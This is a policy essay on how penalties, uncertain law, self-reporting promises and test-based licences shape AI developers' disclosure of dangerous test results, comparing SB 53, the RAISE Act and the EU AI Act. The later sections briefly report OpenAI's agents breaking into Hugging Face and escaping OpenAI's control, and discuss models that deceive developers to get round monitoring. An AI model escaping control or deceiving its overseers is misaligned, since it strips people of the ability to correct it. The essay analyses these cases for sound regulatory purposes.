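The company can choose 1989 and truthfully report a cut of 2 million tonnes. Larkfield could choose among its four test scores in the same way.

Kim and Lyon (2011) found in *Strategic environmental disclosure* that companies in a voluntary emissions registry, as a group, reported reductions while their emissions rose. Companies outside the registry reduced their emissions over the same period. Participants tended to be large companies under strong regulatory pressure. Pressure from environmental groups made companies less likely to take part, which suggests that the groups regarded the registry as a way to mislead the public.

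The evidence of selective reporting is strong because Kim and Lyon could compare the companies' claims with a separate record of the fuel they burned. The comparison with other companies doesn't show that the registry raised emissions. The early version of their paper found that participants faced growing demand, so their emissions might have risen anyway. Kim and Lyon found that taking part had no significant effect on changes in carbon intensity, which is emissions adjusted for the size of a company's operations.

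In 2006 the US Department of Energy (DOE) revised its guidelines for voluntary greenhouse gas reporting and required participants to report reductions for the whole company. The new rules also covered independent verification. In 2025 the department proposed to rescind the rules on reporting, certification and verification. Lewis (2025), in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*, supported the proposal on behalf of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

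The causal evidence is better for a later programme that required large sources of greenhouse gases to disclose their emissions. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) compared changes from 2004 to 2018 at US power plants that had to disclose with changes at plants that did not. This comparison removes the effect of any trend both groups shared. *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants* (Muller, 2024) presents the result as evidence that disclosure laws can change companies' behaviour. The design is still weaker than an experiment, since the two groups might have changed differently for other reasons.

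Voluntary AI safety reports are more like the original registry than the Audit Policy, because developers largely choose what to include. Kim and Lyon could expose selective reporting only because the companies had to file their fuel use elsewhere. Outsiders have no comparable record of developers' safety tests.

### How certificates helped Mexico's inspectors

A voluntary programme can help a regulator even if it doesn't change the companies that join. Mexico's environmental enforcement agency launched its Clean Industry Program in 1994. Foster and Guttierez explain in *The Informational Role of Voluntary Certification* that a plant pays an independent firm from the agency's list to audit it and identify what it must do to meet existing pollution standards. Once the plant meets them, the agency certifies it and exempts it from inspections for at least two years.

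In Foster and Guttierez's model, each plant chooses the cheapest of three options.

| Option | Cost to the plant |
|---|---|
| Comply without a certificate | *C* + *d* |
| Comply and get a certificate | *αC* + *βd* + *μ* |
| Break the rules | *P* × *M* |

Here *C* is the usual cost of compliance in the plant's industry and *d* is the additional cost at that plant. *P* is the chance of an inspection and *M* is the fine. The constants *α*, *β* and *μ* describe how a certificate changes the cost, through audit fees, new equipment and benefits such as better terms on loans. The regulator knows *C* but can't see *d*. Foster and Guttierez infer from their data that *β* is greater than 1, so certificates are relatively expensive for plants with a high *d*. The plants that find compliance easiest get certificates, those in the middle comply without certificates, and the rest break the rules.

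Suppose an industry has 100 plants, the agency can inspect 20 of them a year, and the fine is $300,000. Each plant has a 20% chance of inspection, so breaking the rules costs $60,000 on average. If 40 plants that already comply get certificates, the agency can spread the same 20 inspections over the other 60. Each of those plants then has a one in three chance of inspection, which raises the average cost of breaking the rules to $100,000. A plant that could comply for $80,000 now does so, although the certified plants are no cleaner than before.

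Foster and Guttierez looked for this pattern in 160 industrial sectors, comparing inspections in 1992–1995 with those in 2003–2006. Sectors with more inspections before the programme later had more certificates, and the statistical evidence for this is strong. Inspection rates also rose more in those sectors, as the model predicts, but the evidence for this is weaker. The estimated coefficient of 0.39 (standard error 0.23) is significant only at the 10% level.

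The researchers used inspection rates for the same sectors in the United States to isolate differences that events in Mexico did not cause. This makes the evidence more credible than a simple correlation, but they had no Mexican sectors without the programme for comparison. They also inferred from the model that uncertified plants complied more, rather than measuring it directly.

It is not clear that only the cleanest plants joined. *Voluntary environmental regulation in developing countries* (2010) notes that voluntary programmes in rich countries sometimes fail because they mainly attract companies that are already fairly clean. But in Mexico, later research found that a fine roughly doubled a plant's likelihood of getting a certificate for the next three years, so some plants apparently joined because inspectors had already caught them breaking the rules.

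Investors may also have learned something from the certificates. Foster and Guttierez examined 25 certification dates at four companies listed on the Mexican stock exchange. On the day of certification, the company's shares returned about 0.8 percentage points more than on the surrounding days, after adjusting for the wider market. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study covered only four companies and the result was again significant only at the 10% level.

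An AI regulator might use certificates in the same way, spending less time on developers that pass an outside audit and more on those that don't. The small number of developers is less of an obstacle here, since even one developer's certificate could free staff to examine another. But the regulator would need a clear standard for auditors to apply and enough inspectors to make the exemption valuable. It would also need auditors it could trust, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gave reason to doubt auditors who are paid by the companies they audit.

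The Mexican exemption would also last too long for AI. A factory may use the same equipment for many years, but a developer could release several new models within two years of its audit.

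## What happens when penalties are uncertain?

An uncertain penalty can make a developer too careless or too careful, and it can make reporting look safer or riskier than silence. The effect depends largely on what the developer is uncertain about. A factory that reports a leak to the EPA can usually look up the rule it broke and the terms on which the agency reduces penalties, but an AI developer with a dangerous test result often has to guess at both.

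Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer whose model scored 70% on dangerous chemistry questions, is deciding whether to tell the regulator. It may not know:

- whether the regulator would find out anyway
- whether the law requires a report, if the law mentions only "serious" risks
- whether the fine for silence would be $1 million or $50 million
- whether the regulator's own tests would lead it to the right conclusion about the model.

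*Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) concludes that how legal uncertainty affects firms depends on its source and on how authorities enforce the law.

### When the law is unclear

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) showed that a firm unsure of what the law requires may take too little care or too much. Other researchers usually cite the pair's later article on the same problem, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

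In the 1985 model, a firm chooses its level of a harmful activity, *x*, so a lower *x* means more care. The firm gains *B*(*x*) and other people lose *L*(*x*). The firm doesn't know where a court will draw the line, but it knows the chance, *F*(*x*), that the court will find its choice unacceptable and make it pay for all the harm. It therefore expects to end up with

*B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*) × *L*(*x*)

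Society would prefer the firm to maximise *B*(*x*) − *L*(*x*). The firm's objective differs because of *F*(*x*), which distorts its choice in two ways. First, more care reduces the harm, but the firm counts only part of that benefit because it might never have had to pay, so it tends to take too little care. Second, more care lowers the chance that the firm has to pay at all. This benefits the firm but not society, since somebody else then bears the remaining harm, and it pushes the firm to take too much care.

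At the level that is best for society, *x*\*, the firm has a reason to take less care if

[1 − *F*(*x*\*)] × *L*′(*x*\*) > *F*′(*x*\*) × *L*(*x*\*)

and more care if the inequality is reversed. Here *L*′ is how fast the harm rises as the firm becomes less careful, and *F*′ is how fast the chance of liability rises.

A hypothetical developer decides how many weeks to spend on safety tests, which cost $1 million a week. The last two columns show its expected costs under two unclear standards, with the chance of liability in brackets. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

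| Weeks of testing | Expected harm | Tests plus harm | Developer's cost if the law is slightly unclear | Developer's cost if the law is very unclear and weakly enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 24 | 24 (100%) | 11 (35%) |
| 6 | 14 | 20 | 18.6 (90%) | **10.2** (30%) |
| 8 | 10 | **18** | 13 (50%) | 10.5 (25%) |
| 10 | 8.5 | 18.5 | **10.9** (10%) | 11.7 (20%) |
| 12 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 12 (0%) | 13.1 (15%) |

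Eight weeks of testing is best for society. If the law clearly requires eight weeks, the developer tests for exactly that long. If the law is slightly unclear, the developer tests for ten weeks, because the extra two cut its chance of liability from 50% to 10%, even though the court is as likely to demand too much testing as too little. If the law is very unclear and weakly enforced, extra weeks do little to protect the developer, so it stops at six.

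### Bigger fines can make this worse

The traditional remedy for a low chance of punishment is to divide the fine by that chance. In the last column, the developer has a 25% chance of liability after eight weeks of tests, so the rule would quadruple the fine. The developer would then test for 12 weeks, four more than it should. Doubling the fine is enough to get eight weeks of tests. If the law is only slightly unclear, the fine should be smaller than the harm, and a fine of 40% of the harm brings the developer back to eight weeks.

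Calfee and Craswell prove that when firms have to pay for all the harm, the right multiplier is always smaller than the traditional one. The traditional multiplier is correct if the court charges the firm only for the harm it would have avoided by meeting the standard. Without any multiplier, charging firms this way never leads to too much care but can lead to too little.

A regulator could also change the standard. If it asked for six weeks of tests instead of eight, with the same margin of error, the developer would have a 10% chance of liability after eight weeks and none after ten, so it would choose eight. Calfee and Craswell warn that regulators know little about how changing the official standard affects what courts decide.

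*Probabilistic Compliance* recommends increasing damages when detection is uncertain but not when the law is unclear. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, finds that under some ways of setting fines, dividing the harm by the chance of punishment generally gives the wrong penalty. An AI regulator therefore needs to know why a developer might escape punishment. A larger fine may help if inspectors rarely visit, but if nobody knows what the law means, the regulator would do better to explain it.

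Too much caution in reporting can be a problem, even when a model could cause a disaster. A developer that doesn't know which results it has to report may send all of them, and a small agency may then miss the important one among hundreds of trivial reports.

Developers might welcome clearer rules. According to the paper by Baker and Raskolnikov that the blog post summarises, more uncertainty may only slightly raise or lower a firm's care, but it directly lowers the firm's profit. This harm arises when enforcement is targeted, meaning that worse conduct is more likely to attract the regulator's attention. Large companies lobby agencies to clarify vague standards, according to Baker and Raskolnikov, and will accept less favourable rules if they are clear. An AI regulator could therefore ask for somewhat more disclosure in return for a precise list of what developers must disclose.

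### When the size of the fine is unclear

A developer that cares only about its average loss is indifferent between a guaranteed fine of $12 million and an even chance of paying nothing or $24 million, but one that dislikes risk prefers the guaranteed fine.

Suppose a small developer has $25 million and a 20% chance of being caught. To represent its dislike of risk, assume it values each outcome at the square root of the money it has left. If the fine is exactly $12 million, its average loss is $2.4 million, but it would pay up to about $2.7 million to avoid the risk. If the fine is equally likely to be zero or $24 million, the average loss is the same, but the developer would pay up to about $3.8 million. An unpredictable fine therefore makes the developer more willing to report, as long as it knows exactly what reporting will cost.

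Unpredictable fines may deter a cautious small developer more than predictable ones, but the possibility of bankruptcy can reverse this effect for a developer that doesn't mind risk. Suppose such a developer can pay at most $25 million, and the regulator replaces a fixed $24 million fine with an even chance of no fine or a $48 million fine. The developer's average loss if caught drops from $24 million to $12.5 million.

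*The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) models potential violators and the people who decide whether to punish them. When it is unclear whether someone broke the law, a higher fine may make the punisher less willing to impose it, which weakens deterrence. For example, if doubling a $10 million fine meant that officials were willing to impose it in 25% of cases instead of 60%, the average penalty would fall from $6 million to $5 million.

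### Experiments with unclear enforcement

The 2015 paper tested its model in a laboratory with the "strategy method", in which participants say in advance what they would do in each possible situation. This lets researchers separate how violators respond to the fine from how they respond to a punisher who may be reluctant to impose it.

*Ambiguity and enforcement* examines whether police should reveal where they are watching for speeding. In its model, drivers choose between two roads, and police divide their resources between those roads. The more resources police put on a road, the more likely they are to catch someone speeding there. In the model, police who want to minimise offences should hide their plans from drivers who dislike uncertainty and reveal them to drivers who like it. In the laboratory, participants in the enforcer role came close to the best policy, given how the would-be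 offenders responded to uncertainty.

An AI regulator would need to know how developers respond to uncertainty before deciding whether to publish its inspection plans. A laboratory game can't establish this because it tests individuals, while a company can hire lawyers to estimate its odds of a penalty and may have investors who prefer it to take risks.

*The Framing of Information and Effective Enforcement Mechanisms* describes an experiment on vague fines. Each participant drew a card numbered from 1 to 5, reported the number, and received twice the number reported. The experimenters checked 20% of reports and fined anyone they caught lying. They tested whether people responded differently to full and partial information about the possible fines.

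A participant with a 1 could gain 8 by reporting a 5. With a 20% chance of a check, the fine would have to average more than 40 to make this unprofitable. The experimenters chose fines no larger than the benefits of lying, so a participant who cared only about the average payoff would always have lied. The wording of the fines could make a difference only when the gain from lying was moderate, because no scheme prevented lying when the gain was too large and every scheme worked equally well when it was too small. A vague threat is therefore unlikely to persuade a developer to report if it stands to lose a lot by doing so.

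### Will the regulator keep its promise?

A developer that reports a problem also has to trust that it will get the reduced penalty. Suppose the regulator promises not to fine developers that come forward, but keeps the promise only with probability *h*. If it breaks the promise, the developer pays the full fine, *s*. A silent developer pays *s* with probability *p*, the chance of detection. Reporting therefore costs (1 − *h*) × *s* on average and silence costs *p* × *s*, so reporting pays only if

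*h* ≥ 1 − *p*

If the chance of detection is 30%, the regulator has to waive the fine, as promised, in at least 70% of reported cases, or reporting becomes riskier than staying silent. The same threshold applies to a risk-averse developer, because the possible fine is the same either way.

Reporting also delays launches and loses customers, so a reliable promise matters more. The last column of this illustrative table uses the earlier example, in which the fine is $10 million, reporting costs $5 million in delay and lost business, and discovery costs $10 million on top of the fine.

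| Detection probability | How often the promise must hold if only the fine matters | How often it must hold with the other costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | Even 100% is not enough |
| 20% | 80% | Even 100% is not enough |
| 25% | 75% | 100% |
| 30% | 70% | 90% |
| 40% | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

A regulator's promise to waive fines for disclosed problems has to be most reliable for the problems the regulator is least likely to find. A developer with a 5% chance of being caught over an internal experiment would need to be at least 95% confident that the regulator would keep its promise, even if the fine were the developer's only concern.

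A promise to reduce the fine, rather than waive it, must be even more reliable. If the regulator promises to charge $1 million instead of $10 million, and the chance of detection is 30%, it must keep that promise about 78% of the time.

A new AI regulator has no record of keeping promises, and it may be tempted to break one once it has the developer's report. It may also face pressure to punish a developer that confessed if a serious accident follows. Other authorities add to the risk. Suppose four authorities could each impose the full fine, and each independently has a 90% chance of honouring the promise. The chance that all four will honour it is then only 66%, which is too low to justify disclosure when the chance of detection is 30%. A discount written into law and binding on every authority would be worth more to a developer than an agency's policy statement.

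### When courts make mistakes

Even if the regulator finds a violation, it may fail to prove it. Friehe (2006), in *Fairness and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, accounts for this by multiplying the chance of detection by the chance that a court convicts a guilty party. Friehe cites estimates that courts err in about one case in eight. If a guilty developer has a 30% chance of detection and, if detected, a seven-in-eight chance of conviction, its chance of paying the fine is about 26%. The regulator now has to keep its promise 74% of the time instead of 70%.

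Courts may also convict innocent developers. Suppose a developer that did nothing wrong has a 30% chance of being investigated and then a 10% chance of being convicted, with a $10 million fine. Its expected loss is $0.3 million, so it would rather confess if the penalty for confessing were lower than that. In Friehe's model, the penalty for reporting is set high enough to prevent false confessions. If an AI regulator offered amnesty with no penalty, it could receive many reports from developers that only feared they had broken a vague rule. Some of those reports would be useful, but the regulator would have to spend time reading them all.

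Friehe also finds that encouraging some self-reporting is worthwhile even if it saves the authorities no money. When a guilty party confesses, the court no longer has to rely on doubtful evidence, so fewer guilty parties escape punishment. This benefit would matter for AI because experts can disagree about what a test result proves.

### Could higher damages lead to less disclosure?

A harsher penalty for silence can make silence more attractive, contrary to what the argument so far assumes. Ronald Dye found in 2017 that damages paid to misled buyers can have this effect. Buyers who expect compensation worry less about what a silent seller may be hiding, so they pay more for its product, which gives the seller more reason to stay silent.

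In the earlier example of 1,000 developers, half have a safety score equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and half have no result. Suppose investors value each developer at its score if it discloses one, and at their best estimate if it doesn't. Hidden scores later come to light, and a developer that hid one must repay part of what investors overpaid.

| Share of the overpayment returned | Developers hide scores below | Developers hiding a result |
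|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.414 | 207 |
| 50% | 0.449 | 225 |
| 90% | 0.488 | 244 |

The effect depends on who receives the penalty. If the developer paid a fixed fine to the government instead of compensating investors, investors would have no insurance and fewer developers would hide their results.

Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024), in *Damages and Materiality*, find that Dye's result can reverse when firms decide what to disclose over time. In their model, a firm must publish its value on fixed dates, and its managers receive private news at random moments in between. The managers can be "sparing" and disclose only news above a certain threshold, or "candid" and disclose everything.

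While a firm discloses sparingly, investors become more suspicious the longer it stays silent, so its value falls, and its threshold for disclosure falls too. If the firm becomes candid, silence means only that it has no news, so its value stops falling. The managers decide when to switch. Their rewards depend on the firm's value, but they also face a penalty for excessive candour and possible damages if the next compulsory report disappoints investors.

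Higher damages have two effects on a firm that discloses sparingly at first and later becomes candid. Suppose that, without damages, a long silence would reduce the firm's value from 100 to 60. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski measure damages with a "litigation charge" between 0 and 1, which the court multiplies by the proportion of the expected value that investors lost. The silent firm's value falls only to 68 with a charge of 0.2, and only to 72 with a charge of 0.3. Raising the charge from 0.2 to 0.3 would therefore lead the firm, while it is still sparing, to hide news worth between 68 and 72. But the higher charge also makes the firm become candid earlier, perhaps in week 30 instead of week 40, so it discloses everything, including its worst news, for ten more weeks.

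The model's main theorem compares the disclosures lost with those gained:

- If the charge is low, raising it reduces disclosure overall, as Dye found.
- If the charge is in a middle range, raising it increases disclosure overall, because firms become candid early enough.
- If the charge is high, firms are candid from the start.

The low range disappears if the penalty for excessive candour is small enough. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski call the middle range a "Goldilocks interval". They also study materiality, the rule that investors can sue only over a sufficiently large loss. Raising the minimum loss lowers the threshold for disclosure, which partly offsets the insurance effect. They say it also makes firms become candid earlier, but by their own account of the timing, this seems true only for some minimums.

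A regulator that increases penalties a little could therefore make disclosure worse, while a larger increase could improve it. Nobody has estimated where the middle range lies for AI developers, so a regulator can't get it from the model. The model also assumes that investors can tell when a firm has become candid and that the firm's true value emerges on a known date. With AI, an outsider would struggle to tell a candid developer from one that only claimed to be candid, and a dangerous ability may never come to light.

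The system can also punish firms that hid nothing. In the model, some firms stay silent because they have no news. They can't prove this, and they pay damages when their value turns out to be low. An AI developer that honestly missed a danger could be in the same position.

Gietzmann and Ostaszewski also discuss a 2024 model by Schantl and Wagenhofer in which managers suffer a fixed loss of reputation if they withhold news. Managers in that model disclose good news and very bad news but withhold anything in between. If AI developers behaved the same way, the regulator would hear about the worst results but could miss earlier, milder ones that might have warned of them.

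### Licences that depend on noisy tests

A regulator may also be wrong about whether a model is safe enough. It usually sees only a sample of the model's answers, and a model that fails on one sample may pass on another. If developers can try repeatedly, even a small error rate gives them a large chance of getting an unsafe model passed. A test that wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 such models, if the results are independent.

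In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study when a regulator can design rules that make unsafe providers choose to stay out of the market. Each provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence limits how much the provider can charge for its service, based on its test results. A provider that expects good results can choose a licence that rewards them.

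- **Obedience:** no provider that breaks the requirement can expect to recover its entry fee, whichever licence it chooses.
- **Feasibility:** every provider that meets the requirement can find a licence that it expects to be worth more than the fee.

Suppose a licence lets a provider earn $250 million if it passes a test and nothing if it fails, and the entry fee is $15 million. An unsafe provider with a 10% chance of passing by luck expects to earn $25 million before the fee, so it enters. If its chance is 6% or less, its expected earnings don't exceed the fee and it has nothing to gain by entering. A safe provider needs more than a 6% chance of passing to profit from entering. If the market were worth $1 billion and the fee stayed the same, the regulator could allow unsafe providers at most a 1.5% chance of passing if it wanted to deter them. An error rate that scientists would normally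 accept may therefore be far too high for a valuable AI model.

A provider can also bet on a series of test results. Suppose the requirement is to answer more than 70% of questions safely. The provider starts with its $15 million fee. Each safe answer increases the value of its licence by 15%, and each unsafe answer reduces it by 35%. A provider whose true rate is exactly 70% breaks even on average. One that gives 80 safe answers out of 100 ends with a licence worth about $195 million, while one that gives 60 ends with about $2,000.

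### Why two failing models can pass

Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can meet both conditions if and only if the set of failing results is closed and convex. A set is convex if any mixture of two results in it is also in it. A set is closed if it includes its boundary, so if models below 70% fail, a model at exactly 70% must fail too. If it passed, any licence profitable for it would also be profitable for some models just below 70%, because they are so similar to it.

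Many sensible rules fail the convexity condition. Suppose a model must refuse more than 70% of dangerous requests in chemistry and more than 70% in hacking.

| | Chemistry | Hacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 55% | Fails |
| Model B | 55% | 90% | Fails |
| Each request goes to A or B at random | 72.5% | 72.5% | Passes |

The developer has improved neither model, but its service now meets the requirement. If Model B refuses a user's hacking request, the user could ask again and might reach Model A.

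No menu of licences can solve this problem. The mixture is half Model A and half Model B, so the value of any licence to the mixture is the average of its values to A and B. For example, a licence worth $14 million to A and $15 million to B is worth $14.5 million to the mixture. A licence can therefore be worth more than the $15 million fee to the mixture only if it is worth more than the fee to A or B. The regulator must either let a failing model make a profit or shut out a service that meets the rule.

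The regulator could treat all such mixtures as failures. This would keep unsafe providers out, but it would also exclude a single model that refuses 72.5% of requests in each area, because its test results look the same. The regulator could instead set a minimum for the average of the two scores. The failing set would then be convex, but a model that refused every chemistry request and only 55% of hacking requests would pass a minimum of 75%.

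The same problem can affect any checklist in which a provider must pass every item. AI safety rules are likely to contain such lists, since a model that is safe in chemistry may be dangerous in hacking. But the theorem applies to regulators that can see only a system's outputs. An inspector with access to the developer's systems could see that the service consisted of two models and test each one.

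### How well the licences worked in tests

In one of three experiments, Singh and colleagues simulated mixing, in which a provider chose at random among three patterns of results that the regulator prohibited. The regulator gave the provider a profitable licence when it compared the provider's results with each prohibited pattern separately, but not when it also prohibited every mixture of the three.

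Another experiment used pictures of land birds and water birds. In the training data, 95% of the water birds appeared against water, so a model could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. The researchers trained one model in the ordinary way and a second with a method that reduces this error. The regulator used the first 300 samples to set its baseline. After that, the second model's licence grew to the maximum of 250, while the first model never recovered its fee of 15. The second model's advantage came from the difficult pictures, such as water birds on land.

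The last experiment simulated a fairness rule that allowed a gap of less than 0.6 between the rates at which a model gave two groups a positive result. The regulator's measure tended to exaggerate the gap. A real gap of 0.5 would appear as 0.58 on average, so some providers that narrowly met the rule might stay out. Providers with a gap of 0.45 took part. The measure kept out providers that broke the rule, but it also excluded some that complied.

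These experiments show that the mathematics works in simple cases, but they don't test how companies would respond. Singh and colleagues assume that providers are rational, care about their average profit and know how their models will perform. AI developers often lack that knowledge. A developer that believed its model was safe 80% of the time, when the true figure was 60%, would enter the market and lose its fee, but by then the unsafe model might already be in use.

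People may also respond less precisely than the theory requires. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) moved participants between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, based on their past compliance. Compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted, which the researchers could explain by assuming that participants were not fully rational. If a regulator set its licence fee just high enough to deter a perfectly rational unsafe developer, some unsafe developers would probably still apply.

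The licences also rely entirely on financial incentives. A company might release an unsafe model at a loss to gain users or impress investors, or give it away as a download. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions don't physically prevent anyone from releasing a model, and that the cost of proving compliance could strengthen the largest companies. A regulator worried about catastrophic harm would still need the power to stop a release.

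## What do current AI rules require, and what do they punish?

As of early December 2026, the main AI laws punish large developers for lying about catastrophic risks and for failing to file certain reports. Those reports may not have to include a dangerous test result, especially if the developer never releases the model outside the company. American state laws give officials few ways to find out what a developer has left out. Government testers in the US and UK can learn much more, but only if a developer invites them, and they cannot punish anyone. The EU's AI Act comes closest to combining a power to investigate with a large fine.

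### Three laws compared

California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

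| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, with the same revenue threshold | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally those above 10²⁵ operations |
| What | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, critical safety incidents | Safety protocols, safety incidents | Risk assessments, test results, serious incidents |
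| To whom | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal use | The public and the state | The Commission's AI Office |
| How fast | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Incidents within 72 hours | Incidents within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| How officials check | They review incident reports | A new state office can write rules | They can demand documents and test the model |
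| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Protection for reporters | Confidential incident reports; a ban on retaliation against some employees | General whistleblower law | EU whistleblower law |

California requires any company that trains a large enough model to report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so smaller developers can break the law without risking its fine.

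### Would Larkfield have to report its result?

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer whose model scored 70% on dangerous chemistry questions, is large enough for all of SB 53 to apply. If it launches the model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its own safety framework, along with their results. It doesn't have to publish the questions or the model's answers. It can redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

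Larkfield could still try to publish only its two reassuring scores, the 45% and the 5%. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A court might well find that leaving out the 70% score was misleading, but only if it learned about that score.

If Larkfield keeps the model for its own staff, it doesn't have to publish anything. It still has to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A test of whether customers could use the model to make toxic chemicals might not count as such an assessment.

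SB 53 also sets no minimum standard for testing. A developer has to describe in its framework how it tests for dangerous abilities, and can be fined for breaking that framework. If Larkfield promises to spend two weeks drawing out a model's abilities, it takes on a legal risk that a rival with a vaguer framework avoids. Larkfield can weaken the promise later, but has to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

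Nor is a test result a "critical safety incident". SB 53 lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm (the law defines such a risk by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident)
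- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these covers a warning sign that has not yet hurt anyone. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they escaped OpenAI's control, but no injuries came to light. The break-in would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and the deception showed a higher risk of catastrophe. This helps explain why Arnold and Llerena thought state law arguably did not require OpenAI to disclose the break-in.

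US federal law leaves a similar gap. Public companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide it matters to investors, and state laws cover leaks of personal data (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, loss to investors or harm to consumers.

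The EU asks for more. A developer that has signed the code of practice gives the AI Office a report on each covered model by the time the model enters the EU market, with limited exceptions. The report includes test results and random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so officials can check at least some of the developer's account. The code's deadlines for reporting incidents are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These duties may not cover a model used only internally and never offered in the EU.

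### The clock starts at discovery

California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, says the company claims to have learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Even if the attack had been a reportable incident, the 15 days would have started from that conversation.

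New York may be stricter. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the 72-hour reporting deadline also applies once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. If so, a developer with strong suspicions could not delay its report by leaving an investigation unfinished. But New York Law Journal (2025) cites a press release from the governor that mentions only "determining" that an incident occurred. Both accounts predate the final text of March 2026.

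Under a three-day deadline, a developer may know very little when it reports and may report things that turn out to be harmless. California partly addresses this problem by letting developers amend their reports.

### Eight minutes of revenue

Legislators reduced the fines in both states before the laws were final. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. New York made the same cut for a first violation and lowered its maximum for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

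These are small sums for the largest developers. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Revenue of $65 billion a year is about $178 million a day.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 24 minutes |
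| New York's original maximum for later violations | $30 million | 4 hours |
| EU, at 3% of turnover | $1.95 billion | 11 days |

The EU figure is only a rough guide, because the Commission would use turnover from the previous financial year, which is much lower for a company growing this fast. Actual fines may also be far below the maximum.

The state fines alone give developers little reason to report a problem. A developer that reports on time pays no fine, so under the earlier rule it compares the other costs of reporting, *K*, with *p*(*s* + *L*), where *p* is the detection probability, *s* is the fine and *L* is its other losses if regulators find out. In California, *s* is at most $1 million. Even if the developer were certain to be caught, the fine alone would justify reporting only if *K* were below $1 million. A one-day delay to a product that brings in 1% of Anthropic's revenue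 would cost about $1.8 million.

Any pressure to report must therefore come mostly from *L*, which includes lawsuits and lost customers. In the EU, a 10% chance of the maximum fine would have an expected cost of $195 million by this arithmetic, or a little over a day's revenue.

Penalties can add up across violations, but eighty violations at California's maximum would cost $80 million, less than half a day's revenue. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, an unofficial guide, also lists a New York penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file disclosures. A year without filing would cost $365,000, or three minutes of revenue.

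### What happens to a developer that reports late?

SB 53 has no provision that lowers the fine for developers that report their own violations. A developer that finds an incident and misses the 15-day reporting deadline has broken the law. If it reports on day 40, it risks the same maximum fine as a developer that never reports, and it has given the state evidence of the violation. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, so a court might be lenient, but the developer can't count on that. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, by contrast, facilities knew in advance what they would gain by disclosing violations.

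The EU comes slightly closer to offering a discount on fines. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments the developer made under the code of practice. This rewards a developer for signing the code, not for admitting a particular problem.

California reduces the publicity that comes with reporting. Its public records law doesn't apply to incident reports or internal-use assessments, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals. But officials can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. Nothing in SB 53 stops the Attorney General from using a report to sue the developer that sent it.

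### Who would notice a missing report?

The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer or test a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says that under California's approach, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The state's part is so far much less developed than the developers', and the paper says California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

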